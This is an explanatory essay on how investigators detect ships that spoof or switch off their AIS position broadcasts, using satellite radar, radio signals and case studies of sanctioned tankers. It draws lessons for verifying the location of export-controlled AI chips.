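# What detecting ship location spoofing teaches about verifying where AI chips are

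## How ships and AI chips report where they are

Ships use a radio system called the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed to other ships and shore stations, so that they can avoid collisions. Anyone with a receiver can listen, so governments, companies and campaign groups also use AIS to track ships and look for cargoes that break sanctions. In response, some tanker owners have switched off their transmitters, and others have turned to AIS spoofing, broadcasting or injecting messages with a false position or identity.

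AI chips are the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful ones to China and some other countries, but smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. Members of Congress and researchers have proposed using the chips themselves to verify where they are. Shipping offers relevant experience because ships have reported their own positions for more than twenty years, and a minority of their owners have had good reason to lie about them.

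The most important difference between the two cases is that a satellite can see a ship at sea but not a chip inside a building. A ship's AIS messages are a cooperative signal, meaning evidence that the monitored party itself sends. Investigators can check them against satellite images, which are independent observations because investigators gather them without that party's help. For chips, the closest equivalent to a satellite image is an in-person inspection of the data centre, which requires someone to let the inspector in.

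### What a ship broadcasts

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the AIS requirement in 2000, and all the ships it covers had to comply by the end of 2004. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the requirement applies to ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume.) A ship must keep its AIS running at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. The country whose flag a ship flies may exempt it from carrying the equipment.

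The unit on a large ship sends a short position report every 2 to 10 seconds under way and every 3 minutes at anchor. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Class A AIS Position Report (Messages 1, 2, and 3)* lists the contents of this 168-bit report: a radio identity number, latitude and longitude, speed, course, heading, rate of turn, a status such as "at anchor", and the second at which the navigation equipment fixed the position. Every six minutes the unit also sends the ship's name, call sign, IMO number, type, dimensions, draught, destination and expected time of arrival.

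The position comes from a satellite navigation receiver on board, nearly always GPS, and the AIS unit passes on whatever that receiver supplies. AIS messages give coordinates in steps of a ten-thousandth of a minute of arc, which is less than 20 centimetres in latitude, whether or not the position is true. The message format also includes a code for a positioning system in manual input mode. A deceiver can therefore feed false satellite signals to the receiver, feed false coordinates to the AIS unit, or transmit messages about a ship that is somewhere else or does not exist.

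Shore stations receive these messages only out to about 40 to 60 kilometres from the coast. From 2008 the European Space Agency studied how to pick them up from orbit, and ESA's *Satellite Automatic Identification System (SAT-AIS)* describes the satellites and the commercial tracking industry that followed. A separate message now exists mainly for satellite reception. It rounds the position to a tenth of a minute, about 185 metres of latitude, and carries no time stamp, so the receiving system adds the time.

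These messages contain nothing that lets a receiver confirm who sent them. The U.S. Coast Guard calls AIS an "open, non-proprietary, unencrypted, unprotected radio system" and advises mariners never to rely on it alone. That openness is reasonable for collision avoidance, because ships of every flag, with equipment from every maker, have to understand one another immediately, and a captain who broadcasts a false position in a busy strait endangers his own ship. The IMO did not intend AIS to be a public tracking service. In December 2004, when the requirement to carry AIS came fully into effect, the IMO's safety committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports.

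### Two numbers for one ship

An AIS position report identifies a ship by its MMSI, or Maritime Mobile Service Identity, a nine-digit radio number that national authorities issue under international rules. According to U.S. Coast Guard guidance, the first three digits show the ship's country of registry, so a ship that changes flag needs a new MMSI. Someone has to program the number into the radio, and on the units that large ships carry, the users hold the password that protects the identity fields.

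Many wrong MMSIs are honest mistakes. The U.S. Coast Guard finds users who never entered a valid number and broadcast 111111111 or 123456789. When two ships within range share a number, a navigation display shows them as one vessel that jumps from place to place, which looks much like fraud. Deliberate misuse is an offence in the United States, and the Coast Guard's *Maritime Mobile Service Identity* cites penalties of up to $16,000 for each violation.

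The IMO number is the more permanent of the two identifiers. The IMO introduced it in 1987, partly to prevent fraud, and it stays with a ship for life through every change of name, flag and owner. Since a conference in 2002, the rules have also required ships to have the number permanently marked in a visible place on the hull or superstructure. But a person enters the number that the ship sends in its radio messages, so it can differ from the one marked on the ship.

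That gap is a failure of binding, the link between the credential presented in a check and the physical object it is supposed to represent. The Coast Guard runs a service that compares the identity details in AIS messages with ship registries and flags any mismatch. This catches careless entries and poorly invented identities. A ship that copies every identity detail of another real ship would pass, because the copied details match the registry.

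### Why sanctions gave tanker owners a motive

An honest AIS broadcast normally protects the crew that sends it, but sanctions have given some tanker operators a reason to falsify theirs. The United States and the European Union restrict the Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil trade, so where a cargo was loaded can determine whether the shipowner and the buyer are breaking the law, and an AIS track shows where the ship went to load. *Going dark*, a briefing on AIS spoofing and sanctions by the law firm HFW, describes a case in which ships reportedly took on more than a billion dollars' worth of Venezuelan oil while their broadcasts placed them at Brazilian ports, apparently loading bitumen.

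Woon and Ong's *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet* gives a range of some 600 to 1,400 ships for the "dark fleet" that carries such oil, a figure from January 2024. The term is easily confused with "dark vessel", which means any ship that is not broadcasting AIS, sometimes for lawful reasons. A dark-fleet tanker may broadcast continuously but report a false location. Many of these tankers also transfer oil between ships at sea to hide its origin.

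The false report may also come from someone other than the party under scrutiny. HFW describes how a charterer might order a ship to collect "Iraqi" oil from a storage vessel in Iraqi waters, when that vessel had loaded the oil in Iran under a false AIS position. The collecting ship's own broadcasts would be truthful throughout. AI chips also reach their users through a chain of intermediaries, so their buyers run the same risk.

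### Why the location of a chip matters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls, released its first broad rule on advanced computing chips on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) followed a year later. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later, under a new administration, it announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of it. Earlier that year, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China. An enforcer who finds a controlled chip in Shanghai therefore has to know whether somebody held a licence for it before concluding that there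 was a violation.

The controls depend on more than where the chips are. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since November 2023 the licence requirement has applied to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, wherever they take delivery. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November 2026 rule also requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to such companies remotely. It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying American buyers. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop Chinese and other restricted customers from remotely using chips they may not import.

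So BIS needs to know more than where a chip is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which could be running cloud services for an American company or could belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. The coordinates would be the same in both cases. This is a fair objection to relying on location alone, but a much weaker objection to using location to catch diversion, the plainer offence of moving a controlled chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid.

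AI chips are easy to divert partly because of how companies sell them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the trade in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories outside the United States make them, so American police can't easily reach much of the supply chain. The designer often does not deal with the user. A chip may go to a manufacturer that builds it into a server, then to a distributor, then to a reseller, and then to the company that runs it. At each sale, someone can misstate the next destination, and a seller near the top of the chain may do so in good faith.

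After chips are exported, BIS relies on trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' voluntary disclosures and occasional checks on overseas users. Feldgoise points out that these methods do find smuggling, as several federal indictments show. But they also miss a great deal. One estimate puts the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 at more than 450,000. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, traces restricted chips to Chinese users through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export. BIS also has very limited resources for tracing chips through many countries and companies, according to Transformer's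 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced by Senator Tom Cotton, would require exporters to build security mechanisms into advanced chips before shipping them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives the example of periodically checking a chip's location through contact with a server, and notes that exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

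### Attestation, and five questions for any location check

Unlike an AIS unit, a chip can in principle prove its identity. It could do this through attestation, a cryptographic reply that proves a device's identity or state using a secret key stored in the device. The checker sends a fresh random number, the device signs it with the key, and the checker tests the signature against a public record of that device. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old reply won't pass the check.

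Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, include the verification of chip location in their catalogue of unsolved problems. Experience with ships suggests breaking it into parts:

1. Is the identity genuine?
2. Is the position genuine?
3. Does the credential belong to the object it is supposed to represent?
4. What does silence mean?
5. What happens after someone finds a discrepancy?

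AIS is weak evidence of a ship's identity. HFW reports that the US Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers American sanctions, has mistakenly targeted innocent ships because tankers were using other ships' identities. Attestation is much stronger evidence of a chip's identity, but it proves only that something holding the chip's key has replied, so its reliability depends on how hard the key is to extract. A valid reply is also of little use to an enforcer who has no record of where the chip should be, which is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips, their owners and their approved locations.

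A signature doesn't prove where a chip is, so location needs separate evidence. Each chip could have a GPS receiver, as ships do, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that GPS-based methods aren't secure enough. His team prefers to measure how long a chip's reply takes to reach trusted servers at known locations, which limits how far the chip can be from them.

A missing signal is harder to interpret than a false one. A ship may vanish from AIS because it has sailed beyond the range of shore stations, because its equipment has failed, or because its captain is hiding something. American rules let a crew switch AIS off when broadcasting would endanger the ship, provided the crew reports it and logs the reason. During the fighting between the United States and Iran in 2026, many innocent ships near the Strait of Hormuz switched off AIS for safety, and according to HFW, their records could not be told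 apart from those of deliberate evaders. Radar satellites can help by finding ships that are not transmitting, even at night. Woon and Ong found that the commercial tracking platform they tested could not locate tankers that had switched off AIS entirely, because it did not incorporate satellite imagery. A chip that does not respond may be broken, unplugged, still in its crate or running in a forbidden data centre, and satellites cannot show which.

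Finally, a discrepancy is only useful if someone acts on it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) treats location checks as a source of leads and recommends physical inspections to investigate them. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and verifying its location, however often the chip changes hands. Otherwise, each seller can assume that the next one is keeping track.

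## Satellite surveys of ships that do not report

AIS data include only ships that transmit, so counting the ships that do not requires a sensor that works without the crew's help. Most researchers use synthetic aperture radar (SAR), satellite radar that detects ships through cloud and at night. The European Space Agency publishes free images from its Sentinel-1 radar satellites, and researchers led by Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit, have compared several years of these images with AIS records. About three-quarters of the industrial fishing vessels they found in the images were missing from public AIS data, as were about a quarter of other ships.

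### How researchers match radar images to AIS

Those figures come from *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024), which analysed radar images from 2017 to 2021. The images covered a little over 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

Calm water reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite, while a metal ship reflects a lot and appears as a bright spot. Software compares each pixel with the sea around it and flags the pixel if

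*x* > *μ* + *nσ*

Here *x* is the pixel's brightness, *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of brightness in the surrounding water, and *n* is a threshold. The team set *n* between 14 and 24, adjusting it by satellite and period to keep the detection rate steady. Comparing each pixel with the water around it matters because rough sea is also bright on radar.

A neural network then classifies each flagged object as real or false and estimates its length. In tests, it classified about 97% of objects correctly, and its typical error on length was 22 metres, roughly one pixel. Another network labels the object as a fishing vessel or something else, with about 90% accuracy, based on whether its size and location are typical of fishing vessels. The images are too coarse to identify a ship by its appearance, so this network uses the estimated length and the surroundings, including water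 depth, distance from port, sea temperature and the usual traffic in the area.

The last step is to match the objects to AIS. A satellite rarely takes its image at the exact moment a ship transmits, so the software has to work out where each broadcasting ship probably was. The simplest way is to draw a line between the AIS positions before and after the image. Paolo and colleagues instead used a year of AIS data to build maps of where a ship of a given class and speed is likely to be some minutes before or after a known position. They scored each possible pairing of a ship with a radar object as

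score = *p* × *L*<sub>detect</sub> × *L*<sub>match</sub>

where *p* is the value of the probability map at the object's location, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is the chance that the radar would have picked up that ship, and *L*<sub>match</sub> reflects how well the length in the ship's AIS record agrees with the length on radar. The algorithm accepts the best pairing, removes it from the list and repeats.

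The team still had to choose the lowest score that would count as a match. A cut-off that is too strict makes ships that do report look dark, while one that is too loose pairs dark vessels with other ships' signals. The team estimated that 17 million AIS-equipped vessels should have been visible across all the images, and chose the cut-off that produced 17 million matches. The objects left over are the dark vessels, which the paper calls "not publicly tracked". The same comparison can also reveal spoofing. When radar repeatedly finds no ship at a large tanker's reported position, the tanker is probably broadcasting a false one.

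The team also used AIS to measure how often the radar missed ships. Among ships that had broadcast within two minutes of an image, the radar detected more than 95% of those over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply for shorter ships. This check assumes that silent ships reflect radar about as well as broadcasting ships of the same length. That probably overstates how well the radar detects small silent boats, since wood and fibreglass reflect less than metal.

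### How many ships are dark

The survey found an average of about 63,300 vessels at any given moment, a little under half of them fishing vessels. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels were dark, compared with 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessels. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how many of the dark vessels were fishing vessels. False detections are a smaller problem. The team checked waters where they expected almost no dark vessels and concluded that at most about 2% of all detections were false.

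The figure for fishing vessels is probably too low, because the radar misses most vessels under 15 metres and small boats are less likely to carry AIS. The figure for transport and energy vessels is less certain and may be too high. Most of those that appeared silent were in Asian waters, where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many may have been broadcasting signals that no satellite picked up. On every other continent, less than 20% of transport and energy vessels appeared silent.

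The share also varies a lot from place to place, so a global average is a poor guide to any one fleet. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) used the same approach in the open ocean between September 2019 and January 2020 to study longliners, which fish with lines that carry many baited hooks. Non-broadcasting vessels accounted for about 35% of longline activity north of Madagascar, but only 10% near French Polynesia and Kiribati's Line Islands.

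Two papers in the same 2025 issue of *Science* examined marine protected areas using more recent data. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025), which covers 2022 to 2024, reports industrial fishing vessels in 47% of coastal protected areas. Of the vessels detected, 67% were dark, rising to 80% in areas under the strictest management category. According to the University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, the overall dark share was about the same outside protected areas, and dark fishing vessels also appeared in protected waters of EU countries, where AIS is mandatory.

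In *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in areas that ban industrial fishing, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters. This is consistent with the 80% figure, which is a share of the vessels present, because very few vessels were present. Quoting only the share would give the false impression that strict reserves are full of poachers.

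In November 2026, researchers published a count that used seabirds instead of satellite images. They fitted the birds with GPS trackers and audio recorders that could pick up the sound of nearby vessels. The University of Oxford's *Unseen but not unheard* reports that at least a third of the vessel detections from northern gannets, and more than a tenth of those from Balearic shearwaters, had no matching public tracking signal. Hou (2026), in the Chinese news report *Seabirds Turn Detective*, notes that the sample was only seven gannets and four shearwaters, and that the method missed some vessels, raised false alarms and did not distinguish vessels by size. The study supports the claim that many vessels are dark, but it can't refine the percentage.

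### Four kinds of satellite data off North Korea

Global surveys show how many vessels do not report their positions, but little about who operates them. In *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (2020), Park, Lee and colleagues learned more about the operators by using four kinds of data to study one region in 2017 and 2018.

They began with 22 days of optical satellite images sharp enough to show objects 3 metres across. They used a neural network to search these for pair trawlers, which work in pairs and so form a distinctive pattern. They then took sharper satellite images of the fleet to confirm what the vessels were, and checked the fleet's size and location against radar images from three satellites. They counted at least 796 pair trawlers in North Korean waters in 2017 and 588 in 2018.

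The other large group, squid boats that attract their catch with bright lamps, showed up on VIIRS, a low-resolution sensor that photographs the whole globe every night. Chinese boats carry up to 700 bulbs and are much brighter than others in the region, so the team could identify them. That added at least 108 vessels in 2017 and 130 in 2018. VIIRS also showed about 3,000 dimly lit North Korean boats fishing in Russian waters in 2018.

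On 24 October 2017, radar and VIIRS covered the same area two hours apart. Only the radar detected the Chinese pair trawlers, and only VIIRS detected the small wooden North Korean boats. A survey using either sensor alone would have left out an entire fleet, with no sign that anything was missing.

Only a fraction of the trawlers used AIS, but the team matched 140 of them to vessels in the optical images and traced their tracks back to Chinese ports. The team could therefore measure the fleet's size from the images and infer its origin from the few ships that broadcast. South Korean inspections also pointed to China. The team compared its estimate of days spent fishing with one based on South Korean coast guard counts of vessels crossing into and out of North Korean waters. The satellite estimate was 70% of the coast guard-based estimate in 2017 and 91% in 2018. The shortfall makes sense,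 because cloud and incomplete coverage hide vessels. The team's estimate that the fleet caught more than $440 million worth of squid is less certain, because it uses catch rates from smaller vessels nearby.

Park and colleagues could also call these vessels illegal without identifying each one. UN sanctions had banned foreign fishing in North Korean waters since September 2017. A vessel without permission from both governments was fishing illegally, and any permission would have broken the sanctions. Few places have rules that leave so little room for an innocent explanation. Park's later article, *No longer a secret*, reports that the fleet's activity was similar in 2019 but fell significantly in 2020. Park suggests the pandemic and closer satellite monitoring as possible reasons, but their effects can't be separated by timing.

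### What each sensor contributes and misses

| Source | What it contributes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | Claimed identity and detailed movements | Ships that do not transmit; signals lost in crowded waters or areas of poor reception |
| Satellite radar | Position and approximate length, at night and through cloud | Names; most vessels under 15 metres; anything between satellite passes |
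| High-resolution optical images | Shape, deck layout and often type of vessel | Ships under cloud; many areas on any given day |
| Night-light images | Nightly global coverage of brightly lit boats | Unlit ships; ships under cloud |
| Radio-frequency detection | Location of a transmitter, whatever position it reports | Ships that transmit nothing |

While both Sentinel-1 satellites were working, they imaged most coastal waters about every six days, so a tanker could load and leave between images. Commercial satellites can return much sooner, but someone usually has to decide where to point them.

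Radio-frequency detection falls between a cooperative signal and an independent observation. A satellite receives a transmitter's signal at a slightly higher frequency as it approaches and a slightly lower one as it moves away. The pattern of this Doppler shift depends on where the transmitter is, so a satellite operator can estimate the location without trusting the coordinates in the message. Spire's *Dark Shipping detection* advertises a service that checks AIS positions this way and can flag a ship that reports itself at anchor while the source of its signal is moving. It gives no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how far a false position must be from the true one for the service to catch it.

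A crew can defeat that check by switching AIS off. But satellites can also detect other signals from ships, such as those from navigation radar. The crew still has to leave that radar on, even though it never agreed to report its position that way. The signals then have to be matched to ships, as radar images do, and *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) analyses one statistical method for doing so.

### Telling a switched-off transmitter from a lost signal

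A radar survey can find a dark vessel without showing why it is dark. In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022) studied fishing vessels that normally broadcast and tried to work out which gaps in their AIS records were deliberate.

They started with AIS data from 2017 to 2019 and discarded gaps that had an obvious technical explanation. They excluded waters within 50 nautical miles of shore, where signals interfere with one another and tracking switches from shore receivers to satellites, and areas where satellites normally received ten or fewer positions per vessel per day. They also dropped gaps shorter than 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies during the day, and required at least 14 received positions in the 12 hours before the gap. If a transmitter was being received clearly in an area of good reception and then went silent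 for at least 12 hours, someone had probably switched it off.

The team tested this rule against deliberate shutdowns that another satellite company had identified. About 86% of the gaps the rule flagged were deliberate. The published scores also imply that the rule missed roughly half of the deliberate gaps, a tradeoff for making few false accusations.

The rule flagged 55,368 gaps, which hid between 3% and 6% of the fishing vessels' time at sea in the area studied. More than 40% of the vessels had at least one gap. These numbers are consistent with the finding that three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels are dark, because Welch and colleagues counted gaps only among vessels that use AIS, and many of the vessels in the radar survey may never have carried it.

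Some of the gaps look suspicious. Many occurred at the edges of countries' exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from shore where a coastal state controls fishing. One vessel, the *Oyang 77*, switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it fishing inside. But tuna boats also went silent in waters with pirates, and trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide them from competitors. Gaps were also common off Alaska, among American trawlers that US authorities were tracking through a separate system. In another case, a vessel turned off its AIS but left on a transmitter on its fishing gear. The signal showed it meeting a refrigerated cargo ship to transfer its catch, which both ships had permission to do.

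Technical problems such as poor satellite coverage may cause most missing data. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes most unseen fishing activity to such problems and only 11% to 16% to crews deliberately disabling their transponders. A few ships may be responsible for most of the deliberate disabling. Adkins (2026), in *Now you see them*, describes a study of thousands of apparently deliberate gaps off West Africa in which 11 ships accounted for 73%. For an inspector with limited time, a ship's record of repeated gaps is much more useful than any single gap.

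### Why an unmatched ship is not proof of an offence

Many ships fall outside the IMO's AIS requirement, and national rules for fishing vessels differ. A ship missing from public AIS data may also still be visible to its own government. *A Synergic Integration of AIS Data and SAR Imagery to Monitor Fisheries* lists two other systems through which ships report their positions. One of these, the Vessel Monitoring System, is for fishing vessels, and governments often keep its data private.

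An investigator needs to know a dark vessel's size and type to judge whether it should have been broadcasting. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) proposes software that estimates both from radar images. Gross tonnage is difficult to infer because it depends on a ship's internal volume, which radar cannot measure. Even with a good estimate, the investigator would still need to determine whether the ship was lawfully exempt.

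Identifying the ship is even harder. SkyTruth (2023), an environmental group that works with Global Fishing Watch, notes that Sentinel-1 images show a vessel's approximate dimensions and no other features. In an article for gCaptain, a shipping news site, two employees of the ship-tracking company SynMax report that its platform recorded more than 35 million vessel detections over two years and matched about 11.3 million of them to a specific ship. SynMax sells help with this problem, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty but little reason to understate its own success rate.

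Repeated imaging can make up for some of this. After the United States sanctioned the tanker *Tasca* in December 2024, its AIS signal disappeared and its crew began repainting the deck from red to green. SynMax says it kept track of the ship in near-daily images because the deckhouses and pipework had not changed. Software can do a simpler version of this matching. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) describes a program running on a satellite that compared two images taken off Dakar and matched eight of ten AIS-verified ships and one dark vessel by their geometry. The program considered only vessels longer than 60 metres. It recognised the dark vessel as the same ship in both images, but this did not reveal the ship's name.

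### Why the count needed an outside observer

AIS data alone suggest that Europe and Asia have similar amounts of industrial fishing, but Paolo and colleagues found in a radar survey that 70% of the fishing vessels detected worldwide were in Asia. Although more AIS receivers could have recovered some of the lost signals, they could not have found vessels that were not transmitting. Until researchers used radar, they had a good count of the ships that reported but no sound way to say what fraction of all ships those were.

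A scheme for checking the location of AI chips would have the same problem. If 99% of the chips in a registry answered their checks, BIS would still know nothing about chips that smugglers had moved before the scheme began or that nobody had registered. When a registered chip does not answer, investigators at least have a serial number and a last known owner. To estimate how many chips are missing from the registry, they would need evidence from outside it, such as trade statistics or satellite images of data centres.

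The radar surveys also suggest how to test such evidence. Paolo and colleagues measured what radar missed by trying it on ships whose positions they already knew. Investigators could likewise test their outside methods on data centres whose owners have declared their chips, and count how many of those chips the methods would have found. The result would probably be too optimistic, because smugglers have more reason than declared owners to hide their data centres.

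## Tankers caught reporting false positions

A tanker that switches off its AIS leaves a gap in its record that insurers, buyers and sanctions officials have learned to ask about. A false track attracts less suspicion because it fills the missing days with an ordinary-looking voyage. Windward, which sells ship-tracking software, reports in *The Dark Side of AIS* that operators moved from silence to false positions after regulators cracked down on silent ships, and cites a 2020 advisory from the US Office of Foreign Assets Control.

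Investigators have still exposed many false tracks. Some contain movements no ship could make. Better fakes look normal, so exposing them takes evidence the ship does not control, such as a satellite image or the location of the antenna that received its signal.

### Kinds of false position and the tests for them

False positions come in three main kinds. An offset track shows a real ship some distance from its true position. An invented voyage is an entire false journey, often including a port call. Injected messages don't come from any ship. In May 2023, for example, ship-tracking software showed tracks on the Black Sea that formed a letter Z, 65 kilometres across. *AIS Data Manipulation in the Illicit Global Oil Trade* (2023), a peer-reviewed study by maritime researchers in Slovenia, Croatia and Poland, notes that the tracks implied a speed of 102 knots, several times faster than any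 tanker.

The simplest test is to divide the distance between two reported positions by the time between them, to see whether a ship could have travelled that fast. The speed and course a ship broadcasts can also reveal spoofing. Lloyd's List's *Spoofing tanker completes Russia cargo STS with sanctions-linked suezmaxes* describes how the supertanker *Atila* broadcast improbable speeds and courses for several days off Morocco while two other tankers were transferring Russian crude to it.

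Real ships at anchor also swing with the wind and current, so their positions scatter. Lloyd's List Intelligence's *The Secret Lives of the Shadow Fleet* (2026) shows three tracks off Malaysia that lack this scatter. One stays at a single point, another follows a perfect circle, and the third goes back and forth along a straight line.

Draught, the depth to which a ship sits in the water, increases when a tanker loads. If a tanker reports a deeper draught after appearing to drift for weeks, it has probably taken on cargo somewhere. Insurance Journal's *Zombie Ships Are Fast Becoming a Feature of Venezuelan Oil Trade* (2025) used draught readings to infer that a tanker arriving off Malaysia from Venezuela was heavily laden. But the crew types the draught into the AIS unit, so a careful crew can enter a figure that fits the false voyage.

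It is harder to fake which antenna receives the signal. AIS radio waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range to about

*D* = 2.5 × (√*h*<sub>1</sub> + √*h*<sub>2</sub>)

where *D* is in nautical miles and *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are the heights of the two antennas in metres. A shore antenna at 49 metres can hear a ship's antenna at 25 metres from about 30 nautical miles away. Three stations near the Romanian port of Constanța, all with low antennas, should reach 40 nautical miles at most. On 9 March 2023 they appeared to receive a signal from more than 450 nautical miles away.

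Unusual layers of air can carry radio signals much further than normal, but no other station in the western Black Sea had such a long range that day. The researchers concluded that a ship reporting such a distant position must really have been near Constanța. They would also have needed the strength and arrival time of its signal to identify such a ship with confidence.

This test works whatever the message contains, because it depends on how far a radio signal can travel. Delay-based location checks for chips rely on a similar physical limit, how fast a reply can travel.

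The most direct test is to look for the ship in a satellite image. Sentinel-1 rarely misses a ship as large as a tanker, so a series of images with no ship at the reported positions is very strong evidence that the positions are false.

### Russian crude off Romania and Greece

The 2023 study used these methods to track Russian oil through ship-to-ship transfers, in which two tankers moor side by side and pump oil from one to the other. These transfers are common and often legal, but they can also hide where oil came from, because the ship that finally delivers a Russian cargo may never have visited a Russian port.

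On 24 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the 20-year-old tanker *New Legend* anchored off Constanța, just outside Romania's territorial waters. It stayed for months, storing oil brought by small Russian tankers. It could hold almost 160,000 tonnes, more than 20 of their cargoes. After ten of the tankers had unloaded, two larger ones, *Beks Swan* and *Kimolos Warrior*, collected the oil. *Kimolos Warrior* transferred its cargo to another ship in Greece's Laconian Gulf on 20 May.

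The Western price cap on Russian crude did not yet exist. Most of this traffic was visible on AIS, and local tugs helped the tankers moor, so the researchers suspected that the authorities knew about it. But in early May, *Beks Swan* and one of the small tankers, *VF-5*, stopped transmitting, *Beks Swan* for 24 hours. Poor reception was an unlikely cause, because receivers were still picking up other ships nearby and maps from the European Maritime Safety Agency showed a 75% to 100% chance of receiving signals there. A satellite photograph from 7 May showed both tankers moored to *New Legend*.

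The study's clearest example of a false position is from September 2023, when AIS showed the tanker *Turba* in the Laconian Gulf turning more sharply than a tanker can, then almost colliding with a ship called *Strea*. *Strea* slowed down, apparently to avoid a ship that was on its electronic chart but wasn't there.

A Sentinel-1 satellite took a radar image of the gulf minutes before the apparent near miss. The researchers plotted the AIS positions on the image and found no ship at *Turba*'s reported position. According to the study, *Turba* was 6 nautical miles away, apparently moored to another tanker, *Simba*. Optical images from the next day showed that *Turba* was still reporting a false position.

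*Simba*'s earlier movements suggest where the oil came from. Five days before, off Constanța, *Simba* had loaded from the tanker *New Trust* while *New Trust* was loading from the small tanker *VF-4*. If *Simba* then pumped its cargo into *Turba*, Russian oil had passed through four ships in less than a week.

The study has strong evidence about *Turba*, but it is best read as a demonstration of method because it does not estimate how many ships sent false positions or how many transfers this hid. The researchers had neither satellite AIS data nor records from Long-Range Identification and Tracking, a separate system through which ships report to their flag states every six hours. They also did not know how well that system resists spoofing. The paper contradicts itself about *Beks Swan*, which is described as silent in the results but as sending false positions in the conclusion.

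### Four tankers 400 miles from their tracks

The study draws on a more detailed reconstruction by Global Fishing Watch (2023). Its software looks for ships more than 80 metres long that are repeatedly missing from Sentinel-1 images of their reported positions. Between January and May 2023, it flagged four tankers reporting positions in the western Black Sea. Their true positions, when analysts could find them, were about 400 miles away, near Russian ports.

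One of the four, *Ginza*, broadcast more than 12,000 false positions in about six weeks. An antenna at Kerch, beside the strait between Crimea and Russia, received them. Since 99% of AIS messages come from within 50 nautical miles of the receiving antenna, analysts had only a few docks and anchorages to search. High-resolution images showed a ship closely resembling *Ginza* at the Russian port of Taman.

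*Tivy Gold* was missing from eleven radar images. On 25 March its track jumped from the Bulgarian coast to the dock at Taman, where the ship really was. Two days later, as the ship left the dock, the track jumped back to the same line of false positions. *Loura B* reported positions inside a small rectangle, as if at anchor, but images showed no ship there.

Analysts never found out where the fourth tanker, *Katsuyama*, spent more than a month. The Kerch antenna had stopped working in late March, and they could not identify any other antenna that had received the tanker's signals. Radar images could show that the reported position was false, but analysts needed further evidence to find the real one.

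The ships' cargoes and the reasons for the false reports are also less certain than the ships' true positions. Three of the four tankers used a berth designated for sunflower oil, and *Katsuyama* later delivered 34,500 tonnes of it to India. The 2023 study nevertheless repeats the finding in its account of the Russian oil trade.

Even a good image may not identify a ship. In July 2024 the supertanker *Oxis* reported a false location while it was between Iran and Oman, collecting about a million barrels of Russian crude. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the tracking firm TankerTrackers.com narrowed the delivering ship down to two Russian state-owned tankers. It was hard to tell which one it was, because the two have the same dimensions and look almost identical from above.

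### How false tracks came to resemble real voyages

Later deceptions were harder to spot from the track alone. In late 2024, the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List investigated gas carriers that appeared to load at Khor al Zubair in Iraq but had probably loaded in Iran. Its article *Fake AIS trails and forged Iraqi documents underpin Iranian gas exports* reports that some ships used the older method and appeared impossibly still, while others broadcast a complete false voyage to the berth and back.

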